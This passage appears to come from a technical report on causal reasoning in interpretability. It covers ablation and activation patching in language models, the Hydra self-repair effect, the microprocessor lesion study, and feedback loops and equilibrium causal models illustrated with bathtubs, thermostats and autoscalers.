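5. *Vary the setup.* Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) recounts, that results can vary substantially with the score and the patching method. New prompts and contexts can also expose changes that were invisible in the original ones.
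6. *Try the opposite experiment.* *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation. The case for a component is stronger if patching it restores a behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, and both results hold on new examples.
7. *Look at later layers, not just at the patch.* The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that are more than 2 units from the natural average on a scale adjusted for normal variation. Liu and Chen found this kind of distance inconsistent. It also grows with the number of dimensions: for a bell-shaped cloud in 1,000 dimensions, a typical natural point is about 32 units from the average, so the threshold needs rescaling. Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges is a more direct test. If the new answer disappears, the patch probably worked by a route the network doesn't normally use. If it remains, an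 unnatural combination of normal values could still be responsible.

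## Interpreting what happens when a component is removed or replaced

Even a clean intervention can be misleading about what a component does. Removing a component shows how the rest of the system behaves without it, and the rest may include a backup, a part that worked with it, or a part that counteracted it. Removing one component is often not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Necessity, sufficiency and three kinds of effect

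A component is *necessary* for an outcome in a given situation if the outcome disappears when we switch the component off. It is *sufficient* if the outcome appears when we switch the component on in a situation where it was off. Activation patching can test necessity by copying the component's activation from a run without the outcome into a run with it, or sufficiency by copying in the other direction.

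The size of an effect also depends on what else we allow to change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines three effects on an output Y of changing a variable Z from z to z′. M stands for all the variables between Z and Y, with values m before the change and m′ after it.

Total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y(do(Z = z))
Direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y(do(Z = z))
Indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y(do(Z = z))

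The small residual stream from the start of the report is the sum of an embedding of 2, a contribution of 3 from component A, and a contribution of 2.5 from component B. Removing A also reduces B's contribution to 1, so the sum falls from 7.5 to 3 and the total effect is −4.5. If we remove A but hold B's contribution at 2.5, the sum is 4.5, so the direct effect is −3. If we keep A but set B's contribution to 1, the sum is 6, so the indirect effect is −1.5.

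The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the output is a sum. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose a lamp is lit when Z or M is on, and M copies Z. Switching Z off puts out the lamp, so the total effect is −1. But the lamp stays lit if we switch Z off and hold M on, so the direct effect is zero. It also stays lit if we switch M off and hold Z on, so the indirect effect is zero too.

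### How gates mislead single removals

Logic gates show the same problem with two separate parts. The table gives the change in Y. A and B both start on for the removals and both start off in the last column.

| Gate | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Switch on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A OR B | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Y = A AND B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With the OR gate, either part is sufficient on its own to produce the output, so someone who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. A server with two power supplies behaves this way. With the AND gate, both parts are necessary, so removing either one eliminates the output. Each part then looks wholly responsible, and the two effects add up to 200% of the output.

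We can detect both patterns by subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect. The result is −1 for the OR gate, +1 for the AND gate, and 0 for two parts that contribute independently.

Sometimes removing a second part repairs the damage from removing the first. Suppose A keeps B switched off, and B blocks Y whenever it is on. Removing A stops Y, which makes A look like a source of Y, but removing B as well brings Y back. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes cases like this in brains, which neuroscientists call the Sprague effect.

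### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests this method, along with several others from neuroscience, on a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording removed single components from the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, nearly unchanged, in an Atari games console.

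A group called Visual6502 had stripped the casing off the chip, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Their simulator computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run Atari games.

Jonas and Kording used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They broke one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which leaves the transistor permanently on. They counted a game as stopped if the processor didn't draw the first frame.

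| Games stopped | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Breaking a transistor by forcing it on can stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running. That effect is real, but Jonas and Kording call the finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", because transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game.

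Suppose such a transistor is part of the circuit that adds two numbers, and breaking it spoils only the carry from the sixth binary digit to the seventh. A game will then fail only if it adds numbers that need this carry while starting up, so breaking the transistor could stop just one game.

Testing only three games also makes transistors look more specialized than they are. Suppose one game in ten needs a certain transistor to start. Removing it would have a 24% chance (3 × 0.1 × 0.9²) of stopping exactly one of three randomly chosen games, but would stop about 100 games out of 1,000. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal stopped none of the three games may be needed after the first frame or in other programs.

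In a draft of their paper, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might conclude that these transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. They changed this to "uniquely necessary" in the published version, which doesn't suggest that running the game is the transistor's function. Even this is slightly too strong, because the study only tested transistors that were stuck on, which is different from removing them. A transistor that is stuck on may hold a wire at zero and disturb circuits that would have worked if it had been stuck off.

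Engineers explain the processor at a higher level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends signals that make the arithmetic unit and the registers (small internal stores) carry it out. Someone who knows that a transistor belongs to the adder, and which sums go wrong without it, can predict which programs will fail, including programs nobody has run, but the list of 186 transistors doesn't support such predictions.

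The methods that only observed the chip had similar problems. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity strongly tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them is directly related to it. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

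### Objections to the chip study

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that brains and processors are "not really comparable", and that one group's failure on a chip doesn't mean a whole field, developing specialized tools and theories over decades, will fail on the brain. Jonas and Kording agree that the two differ, but argue that the chip should be easier, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no limits on what an experimenter can change. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as highlighting deficiencies in "understanding" that arise from current methods. Lewicki's objection matters less for artificial systems, since the chip is itself an artificial system.

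A more practical complaint is that starting a video game involves too many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree, and say that removals would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. In the broken-carry example, a program that only added would fail on exactly the sums that need this carry, which would point to the adder.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that Jonas and Kording's study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data would not have helped. Jonas and Kording make a similar point when they say that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. But someone studying a trained neural network may not know which parts to look for, because nobody designed them.

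Fakhar and Hilgetag instead question the practice of removing one part at a time. They evolved a small neural network to play Space Invaders, and it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. A malfunctioning part can do more harm than a missing one, as with the transistor that is stuck on.

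Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of neurons and estimated each neuron's *Shapley value*, which is the average change in score when that neuron joins the network, taken over all the orders in which neurons could join one by one. The number of combinations doubles with every added neuron, so they sampled 1,000 orders. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important. They also found a few pairs in which removing the second neuron restored what removing the first had disrupted.

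A Shapley value is an average. A and B each get a value of ½ for both the OR gate and the AND gate, so distinguishing a spare from a partner requires looking at the effects of removing pairs. Even a very good ranking of the 6502's transistors by importance would not show that they carry out addition. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's mechanisms to find that its most critical connections were ones through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

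Removing every pair of transistors in the 6502 would take about 6.2 million experiments per game. These experiments could reveal backups among the 1,565 transistors whose individual removal stopped no game, but the experimenter would still need to choose programs that isolate one function.

### The Hydra effect

Language models seem to contain many backup components. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays.

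"The Hydra Effect" measures each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's addition to the residual stream contributes to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

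Later layers were making up for part of the loss. For example, when McGrath and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention output of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, but lower it less when an attention layer that supports that answer is removed.

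Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer adds 10 to the logit of the right answer and later layers restore 7 of that after it is removed, the logit falls by only 3. Measuring the layer's importance by removal would therefore give less than a third of its contribution in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that could hide the effect of removing a component. Let x be the component's output, u the normal value of that output, and y = x + f(x, u) the final output.

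- *Erasure*: f = −x. A later part cancels whatever the component adds, so y is always 0.
- *Self-repair*: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. In the tested case, where x is set to 0, a later part switches on and restores y to u.

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged whether the system has an erasing part or a self-repairing part. But the erasing part is active all the time, while the self-repairing part acts only when something goes wrong.

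It is unclear why a model would develop backups for damage that doesn't occur in use. Wang and colleagues found similar backups in GPT-2 in 2022 and suspected that *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. But the Chinchilla model developed them without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components.

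### Opposition that exists before the removal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, so they don't need to switch on when it is removed. Removing the signal removes the cause of the opposition. They point out that a removal can't show which explanation is right, because it gives only one measurement, which either a switch or a steady opposition could produce.

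Instead of removing a component, they change its signal by a chosen amount, or *dose*. The task is to say whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a partner that is false but otherwise identical. Let a be the activation of an important upstream component, which they call the *core*, on one statement, and a′ its activation on the partner. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a, they set the core to

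a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the partner. If the core is normally 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then setting λ to 1, ½, 0 and −1 on the true statement gives it values of 6, 5, 4 and 2.

They then measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer while the core is at this dose:

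1. Run the statement with the core at the chosen dose, and record the *margin*, the average logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.
2. Run the partner with the core at the mirror-image value. If the core is at 5 in the true statement, it is at 3 in the false one.
3. Copy the later component's activation from the partner's run into the statement's run.
4. Record how far the margin falls. This is the contribution, E.

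A positive E means that the component supports the right answer at that dose, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that for doses between −1 and 1,

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no information, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is called a *counterweight*, and one with a positive γ is called a *relay*.

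Suppose own = 1 and γ = −2. Then E is −1 at λ = 1, +1 at λ = 0 and +3 at λ = −1. The component opposes the right answer in the intact model (λ = 1) and supports it when we neutralize the core (λ = 0). Someone who sees only these two measurements might think that a backup has switched on, but own and γ are the same throughout. Measuring at λ = ½ helps distinguish the two accounts. Under the law, the contribution would be exactly 0, while a switch that has not yet turned on would leave it at −1.

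A counterweight can support the answer overall. With own = 3 and γ = −2, its contributions are +1, +3 and +5, so it always supports the answer but supports it less when the core's signal is strong.

### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. In each model the core was one or two neurons, and replacing their values with those from the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the margin. They chose the later components from the weights alone, looking for neurons and other individual directions that raise or lower the logits of words like "true", "false" or "lie".

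Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The count alone doesn't establish that these 68 respond linearly, because the test only checks whether the slope differs from zero. The other 13 directions may also respond to the core, but too weakly for the experiment to detect.

To test the shape, they fitted each line to the measurements at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted new measurements at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 91% of the variation in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. A typical prediction was off by 9% of the component's range.

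For example, the line fitted to one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma gives contributions of −1.06, −0.33 and +0.40 on true statements at the three doses. Neutralizing the core therefore makes this neuron's contribution less negative, but not positive. The line is only approximate, since the measured contribution in the intact model was −1.42, compared with the fitted −1.06.

A straight line was also not the best predictor of the response at new doses. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues claim only that the response is smooth and roughly linear. Each measurement is an average over hundreds of prompts, so it could change gradually even if the component switched on abruptly at different doses for different prompts.

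The weights provide separate evidence that the opposition exists before anyone intervenes. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the direction each later component reads. Components with a closer match tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the component's ordinary effect on the answer as with γ.

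They also tested the law on GPT-2, using a task that Wang and colleagues had already mapped. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Each attention layer has several *heads* that work in parallel. They used two heads that copy the right name as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the map followed the law, all as counterweights. These seven include five of the heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups.

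One head had by far the strongest response of the seven (γ = −0.89), and earlier researchers had identified it as suppressing whatever the model is about to predict. An eighth head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also held the suppressing head fixed. Much of the core's signal had been reaching the eighth head through the suppressing head. Some of these results depend on the measurement in the intact model. Without it, two of the later heads no longer have a reliable slope, and one head that the core can't reach appears to have one.

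These results change the interpretation of the Hydra effect but not the measurement. The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues described as erasing the answer fit the new account well, since f = −x is a straight line. It is unclear whether the growing attention layers fit it, because Ahmad and colleagues didn't test the Chinchilla model or whole layers. Apart from the GPT-2 test, they studied one task, read the answer at a single token, and chose components for their connection to words about truth. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out that a component with almost no response in the intact model could switch on after a removal.

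### What zero, mean and swapped values measure

Ablation always replaces the old value with another. If the new value is v, its dose is λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. The table uses the core from the earlier example, whose value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

| New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| Average over both kinds of statement, 4 | 0 | 0 |
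| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |

*Zero ablation* measures what happens when a component outputs zero, which may never happen in normal use. It removes both the part of the output that is the same on every prompt and the part that varies between prompts. In the example, it also pushes the core further from the midpoint on both statements. On the false statement, it doubles the core's normal signal, which the researcher meant to delete.

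*Mean ablation* keeps what the component does on average and removes what is specific to the prompt. Over a balanced set of prompts, the average dose is zero, but the dose for a single pair can be large if the component's values on the two prompts are close. For example, if the normal values are 5 and 4.6, replacing the first with an average of 4 gives a dose of −4. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. For the two core heads in GPT-2, 8% and 40% of pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1, where the law holds.

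*Swapping in the partner's value* measures the effect of giving the component the opposite information. This usually does more damage than giving it no information, so it overstates what the model would lose if the component carried no information. Only this method can reverse the signal, because the other two, zero and mean ablation, give the core the same value on both statements.

Many researchers, including McGrath and colleagues, replace a component's values with those from other prompts chosen at random. In a balanced set of true and false statements, about half of the replacements come from the same kind of statement and change little, while the other half reverse the signal. The signal then averages near zero across runs, though it is near zero in hardly any single run. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts to average out this noise.

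Testing several doses avoids having to choose one based on the data, and it shows whether a response is gradual, abrupt or levelling off. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, most responses levelled off beyond λ = −1, so a line fitted to a very strong ablation would have underestimated how sensitive the component is to small changes.

Removing two components together can reveal effects that are masked when only one is removed. Gemma's core consists of two neurons, and 12 of the later directions oppose the right answer in the intact model. At a dose of −3, changing either core neuron alone made three of these directions support the right answer, while changing both made ten do so. When only one neuron was changed, the other still carried part of the signal, so most of the opposition remained.

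Testing every pair is feasible for a few dozen components but not for every neuron in a large model. To run fewer tests, a researcher can start with components that have a large direct effect but a small total effect, since later parts must be offsetting their removal. The researcher can then find which later parts change their contribution and remove those together with the original component.

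## Modelling systems with feedback loops

Compensation inside a transformer can only run forward through the layers, but many other machines compensate through feedback loops. When a busy chip heats up, a controller speeds up the fan to cool it, then slows the fan again as the temperature drops. A causal Bayes net can't represent this loop because its arrows can't form a cycle.

Modellers have three main ways to handle feedback loops. They can use separate variables for each point in time, solve for the state the system settles into, or use Herbert Simon's causal ordering to work out which equation determines which variable. These methods can produce different causal arrows for the same machine.

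### What a loop does to the graph

Suppose X and Y are each on or off, and each is a direct cause of the other. Multiplying one factor per variable gives P(X | Y) × P(Y | X). If each variable matches the other with probability 0.9, the two matching combinations get 0.81 each and the other two get 0.01 each. These four numbers can't be the probabilities of the combinations, because they add up to 1.64 instead of 1.

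A structural causal model is more flexible, because equations that refer to each other can still have a solution. Take this loop:

x = 0.5y + 1
y = 0.5x

In the system x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x, each variable depends on the other. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.25x + 1, so x ≈ 1.33 and y ≈ 0.67. We can also approach this solution by starting both variables at zero and repeatedly updating x, then y, which gives x = 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on. The intervention do(y = 0) replaces the second equation with y = 0, so x = 1.

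Now change the numbers:

x = 2y + 1
y = x

Solving the equations algebraically gives x = −1, but updating from zero gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, and x keeps growing. The system would stay at −1 only if it started exactly there and nothing disturbed it, so the solution doesn't describe a state that the system can reach. Setting y to 0 breaks the loop and still gives x = 1, but it would be wrong to report that the intervention raised x from −1 to 1.

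*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) distinguishes two conditions for loops of the form x = ay + noise and y = bx + noise. The equations have a unique solution whenever ab is not 1, but repeated updating settles only if ab is between −1 and 1. The product is 0.25 in the first loop and 2 in the second, so both have a unique solution but only the first settles.

Data from a loop that settles are still easy to misread. Suppose we add independent noise of equal variance to both equations of the first loop. A regression of y on x then has a slope of 0.8, although forcing x up by 1 raises y by only 0.5. The slope is too steep because noise that raises y also raises x through the return path, which forcing x cuts.

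An outside influence that enters only the equation for x, which statisticians call an *instrument*, gives the right answer without cutting anything. Raising the constant in that equation from 1 to 2 moves x from 1.33 to 2.67 and y from 0.67 to 1.33. The change in y is half the change in x, which matches the 0.5 in the second equation. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a 2025 result by Jin and colleagues for systems with several overlapping loops. If the noise terms are independent and don't follow a bell curve, and no common causes are missing, it is enough for every loop to contain one variable with a known instrument of its own.

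Deleting arrows to remove a loop can hide an effect completely. In an example from *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026), two agents each lower their output by b for every unit the other produces, and each has a setting that raises its own output. With b = 0.5, raising the first agent's setting by 1 lowers the second agent's output by b/(1 − b²) = 0.67 once both have adjusted. A graph with arrows only from each setting to its own agent's output predicts no effect, both in this system and in a second one with b = 0.3, where the real drop is 0.33.

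### Giving each moment its own variables

The most direct repair is to write out time. In the first loop, we can let the values at one step determine the values at the next:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5yₜ + 1
yₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ

All arrows now run from one step to the next, so the graph has no loops. A language model that reads its own output already has this form, with one step per token. For physical systems in which influences take time to travel, *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* treats any loop among variables at a single instant as an artifact of leaving time out of the model.

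In an unrolled model, we have to say when an intervention starts and how long it lasts. Suppose the loop has settled and we set y to 0 for one step. Then x drops to 1 at the next step and eventually returns to 1.33. If we instead keep y at 0, x drops to 1 and stays there. In a model of the settled state, do(y = 0) means keeping y at 0 permanently.

The same distinction matters for some neural networks. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (Besserve and Schölkopf, 2021) builds on *deep equilibrium models*, which contain layers defined by a settled state. One way to compute such a layer is to apply the same function repeatedly until the activations stop changing. If the layer reaches the same state from every starting point, overwriting an activation once during this process has no effect on the final output. To find out what the activation does, a researcher has to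 hold it fixed at every repetition.

Unrolling requires data recorded at least as often as the loop runs. If a log has one row per minute and the fan controller acts every second, each row reflects many rounds of the loop, and the variables within a row again seem to cause each other.

An unrolled model can also be more detailed than the question requires. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes an ordinary structural causal model as a compressed version of a system that changes over time. The compressed version keeps the long-run behaviour and discards everything about timing. Whether this is acceptable depends on the question. In one of Beretta's examples, a government fixes the number of births per year. After about 110 years the population would contain equally many people of every age, but a policymaker would care more about the workforce and the pension system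 in the decades before that.

### Solving for the settled state

If only the long run matters, we can keep the loop and solve its equations together. We then need some assurance that the solution is where the system really ends up. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from a set of differential equations, one for the rate of change of each variable, and give conditions under which an equilibrium causal model follows from them:

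1. Set every rate to zero, and label each resulting equation with the variable whose rate it described.
2. For each variable, hold all the others at fixed values. The variable must settle at a single value, wherever it starts. This value, as a function of the others, becomes the variable's assignment.
3. To model do(X = x), replace the equation labelled X with X = x. Step 2 must also work for the changed system.
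4. Check that the changed system as a whole settles at a single state from every starting point.

If all this holds, the solution of the causal model is the state the system settles into under the intervention, which must hold X constant throughout.

The labels are necessary because an equation like 0 = 2y + 1 − x doesn't show whether an intervention on x or one on y should replace it. (Kalinin's laws without arrows needed a named target for the same reason.)

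The runaway loop shows why step 2 is not enough without step 4. Suppose its variables move smoothly toward the values in the equations, so that dx/dt = 2y + 1 − x and dy/dt = x − y. With y held fixed, x settles at 2y + 1, and with x held fixed, y settles at x. Each variable passes step 2, but they run away when both are free to change.

Mooij and colleagues illustrate a successful derivation with a row of masses joined by springs between two walls. Friction brings the masses to rest, and each one's resting position depends on its neighbours' positions, so the arrows between neighbours run both ways. With two masses, three identical springs, and walls at 0 and 3, each mass rests halfway between its neighbours, so they settle at 1 and 2. Holding the first mass at 1.4 moves the second to 2.2, but holding the second at 2.2 moves the first only to 1.1.

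Mooij and colleagues point out that different dynamics can lead to the same causal model, even when one settles and another doesn't. For example, the equations x = −2y + 3 and y = x have the solution x = 1. Starting from zero and applying the equations in turn gives x values of 3, −3, 9 and −15, which swing ever more widely. But if both variables move smoothly toward the values given by the equations, they settle at 1. This is why a controller that is stable when it acts continuously can become unstable when it acts in large, delayed steps.

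### The filling bathtub

A bathtub with a running tap and an open drain fails step 2. Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon introduced this example, and Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, analyse it in detail. Let I be the inflow, O the outflow, D the depth of the water, P the pressure at the drain and K the size of the drain. With most of the constants set to 1, the equations are

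dD/dt = I − O
dP/dt = r × (D − P)
dO/dt = r × (K × P − O)

We assume that r, the speed at which pressure and outflow adjust, is large. Deeper water raises the pressure, higher pressure raises the outflow, and a larger outflow makes the water shallower.

If we hold the tub's inflow and outflow fixed, the water has no single depth at which it settles. The depth keeps rising if the inflow is larger, falls until the tub is empty if the inflow is smaller, and stays wherever it is if the two are equal. This happens because depth doesn't appear in its own rate equation. Mooij and colleagues show that their conditions require every variable to appear in its own rate equation.

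Causal ordering avoids this problem because it doesn't decide in advance which equation determines which variable. Setting the rates to zero gives:

- depth equation: I − O = 0
- pressure equation: D − P = 0
- outflow equation: K × P − O = 0

The inflow and the drain size come from outside the system. Simon's algorithm looks for the smallest group of equations with as many unknowns as equations, solves it, puts the results into the remaining equations and repeats. With I = 6 and K = 1.2, it goes as follows:

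1. The depth equation has one unknown, O, so O = 6.
2. Now that O is known, the outflow equation has one unknown, P, so P = 6/1.2 = 5.
3. The pressure equation has one unknown left, D, so D = 5.

Each variable gets arrows from the known quantities in the equation that determined it. This gives I → O → P → D, with another arrow from K to P. In this ordering of the settled state, the arrows O → P and P → D are the reverse of the mechanism that operates over time, in which depth drives pressure and pressure drives outflow.

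If we now widen the drain to 1.5, the pressure is still 5 at first, so the outflow jumps to almost 7.5. The water then gets shallower and the pressure falls until the outflow is back at 6, which happens at a pressure of 4. We could have predicted this return from the ordering, since arrows lead from K to pressure and depth but not to outflow.

*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) uses a more realistic law, in which outflow grows with the square root of the pressure. This changes the two pressures from 5 and 4 to 25 and 16. The ordering stays the same because it depends only on which variables appear in which equations. Mooij compares the approach to Modelica, an engineering language in which users write equations without a direction and the software works out what to solve for.

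Causal ordering doesn't remove every loop. In the loops of x and y, both equations contain both unknowns, so the algorithm returns a *cluster*, a group of variables we have to solve for together. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the system settles. If r is 1, the outflow swings above and below 6 for a long time after we widen the drain to 1.5. With a drain wider than 2, the swings grow, although the algebra still gives an outflow of 6.

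### Which equation an intervention replaces

Suppose we want to force the outflow down to 5. We could fit the drain with a pump that removes exactly 5. The pump replaces the outflow equation, but the depth equation still requires outflow to equal inflow, which is 6, so there is no equilibrium and the water rises until the tub overflows. Or we could bail water out with a bucket until the drain carries only 5. This replaces the depth equation, and the pressure settles at 5/1.2 = 4.17.

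Both actions are written do(O = 5), so the usual notation is ambiguous in this system. Mooij resolves this by writing do(f: X = x), where f is the equation that the intervention replaces. The table compares these and other actions, all with the tap at 6.

| Action | Equation changed | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Widen the drain to 1.5 | Outflow | 6 | 4 | 4 |
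| Move the tub to the moon | Pressure | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Pump out exactly 5 at the drain | Outflow | 5 | keeps rising | keeps rising |
| Bail until the drain carries 5 | Depth | 5 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Pour in extra water to keep the depth at 6 | Depth | 7.2 | 6 | 6 |

*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) gives the example of moving a bathtub to the moon. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong, so the outflow drops at first, then recovers as the water rises to about six times its original depth and restores the original pressure. The paper proves that changing an equation's constants can affect only the variables that the equation determines and those that follow from them in the causal ordering, as long as each cluster of equations has a unique solution before and after the change.

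The last row of the table shows the risk of reading the ordering as an ordinary causal graph. Keeping the depth at 6 raises both the pressure and the outflow, because it replaces the equation that had fixed the outflow at 6. Read as part of an ordinary causal graph, the arrow P → D would suggest that changing the depth has no effect on the pressure.

### Why a discovery algorithm can reverse the arrows

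The outflow's return to 6 is an example of *perfect adaptation*. Blom and Mooij detect it from the equations, without a simulation, by applying causal ordering once to the equations of change and once to the equations of the settled state. If arrows lead from an input to a variable in the first ordering but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly, provided that the system settles and nothing happens to cancel the initial response. Some systems adapt perfectly without passing this test, and Blom and Mooij found two chemical examples that pass only after their equations are rewritten.

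Perfect adaptation is a more serious threat to faithfulness than the cancelling error rates in the server example, because it doesn't depend on exact values. The tub cancels the drain's effect on the outflow for every set of constants at which it settles.

Suppose we measure many tubs with different taps and drains after the water level in each has settled. Outflow is then independent of drain size, and inflow is independent of depth once we know the pressure. A discovery algorithm can correctly find these independences and draw O → P → D. Someone who reads the arrows as the mechanism will conclude that outflow drives pressure and pressure drives depth, which is backwards. Blom and Mooij note that Dash had earlier run such an algorithm on simulated tubs and interpreted the result as the causal graph.

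Blom and Mooij also looked for signs of perfect adaptation in a widely used data set on proteins in cells. According to textbooks, a protein called RAF activates MEK, and MEK activates ERK. They wrote a model in which ERK also inhibits the start of the chain, with constants that make RAF and MEK adapt perfectly to an outside signal. They then compared it with the plain chain RAF → MEK → ERK, using data on a drug that keeps MEK from activating ERK. The plain chain predicts that the drug affects only ERK, but the amounts of active RAF and MEK changed too. Of the five observations they list, the plain chain predicts two and their model predicts four. Neither predicts the observation that MEK and ERK appear unrelated.

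On data simulated from the adaptive model, a simple discovery algorithm returns MEK as a cause of RAF, the reverse of the textbook arrow. The real data did not show this pattern at a strict significance level. Blom and Mooij also caution that a model with so many constants can easily fit a few observations, and they don't claim that theirs is realistic.

### Thermostats, autoscalers and the wind tunnel

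Engineers build controllers to produce adaptation on purpose. Suppose a thermostat keeps raising a heater's power while a room is below 20 °C and lowering it while the room is above:

C × dT/dt = H − (T − Tₒ)/R
dH/dt = k × (20 − T)

T is the room's temperature, Tₒ the temperature outside, H the heater's power, C the room's heat capacity, R its thermal resistance and k the speed of the controller. (A household thermostat that only switches the heater on and off works in a similar way, with the share of time that the heater is on in place of H.)

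In the settled state, the controller's equation has one unknown and gives T = 20. The room's equation then gives H = (20 − Tₒ)/R. With R = 0.01 kelvin per watt, the heater uses 1,000 watts when it is 10 °C outside and 2,000 watts when it is 0 °C. Opening a window that halves R also doubles the power. The room temperature stays the same throughout, so if we only look for correlations with it, the weather, the window and the heater all seem to have no effect on the room. The effects of the cold weather and the open window both show up in the log of the heater's power.

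A thermostat regulates its sensor's reading, which may differ from the temperature of the room. Blom and colleagues point out that a thermometer's reading doesn't normally affect a room's temperature, but does if someone uses it to adjust the heating. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and a lamp warms its sensor by 3 degrees. The room settles at 17 °C, but the log still shows 20 °C, so detecting the error takes a second thermometer.

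Some controllers adapt only partially. Suppose the heater's power is proportional to the shortfall, H = 1,000 × (20 − T). The room then settles at 19.1 °C when it is 10 °C outside and at 18.2 °C when it is 0 °C. Both equations now contain T and H, so causal ordering puts the two variables in one cluster and no longer predicts adaptation. But a 10-degree change outside changes the room temperature by only 0.9 degrees, which noise could easily mask. Even a controller that adapts perfectly stops doing so when it reaches its limit. A heater with a maximum of 1,500 watts can only keep this room at 15 °C when it is 0 °C outside.

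An *autoscaler* is a program that rents more servers when the existing ones are busy and releases them when they are idle. Suppose each server can handle 100 requests per second and the autoscaler is set to keep servers 50% busy. A load of 500 requests per second then requires 10 servers. If the load rises to 800, the servers become 80% busy until the autoscaler brings their number to 16. Now suppose the load stays at 500 but a new software release makes each request take 60% more work. The servers again become 80% busy, and the autoscaler brings their number to 16.

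Server utilization returns to 50% after both events. The number of servers shows that something has changed, but not what. An operator can find out by dividing the load by the number of servers. The result stays at 50 requests per server after the rise in load but falls to 31 after the bad release.

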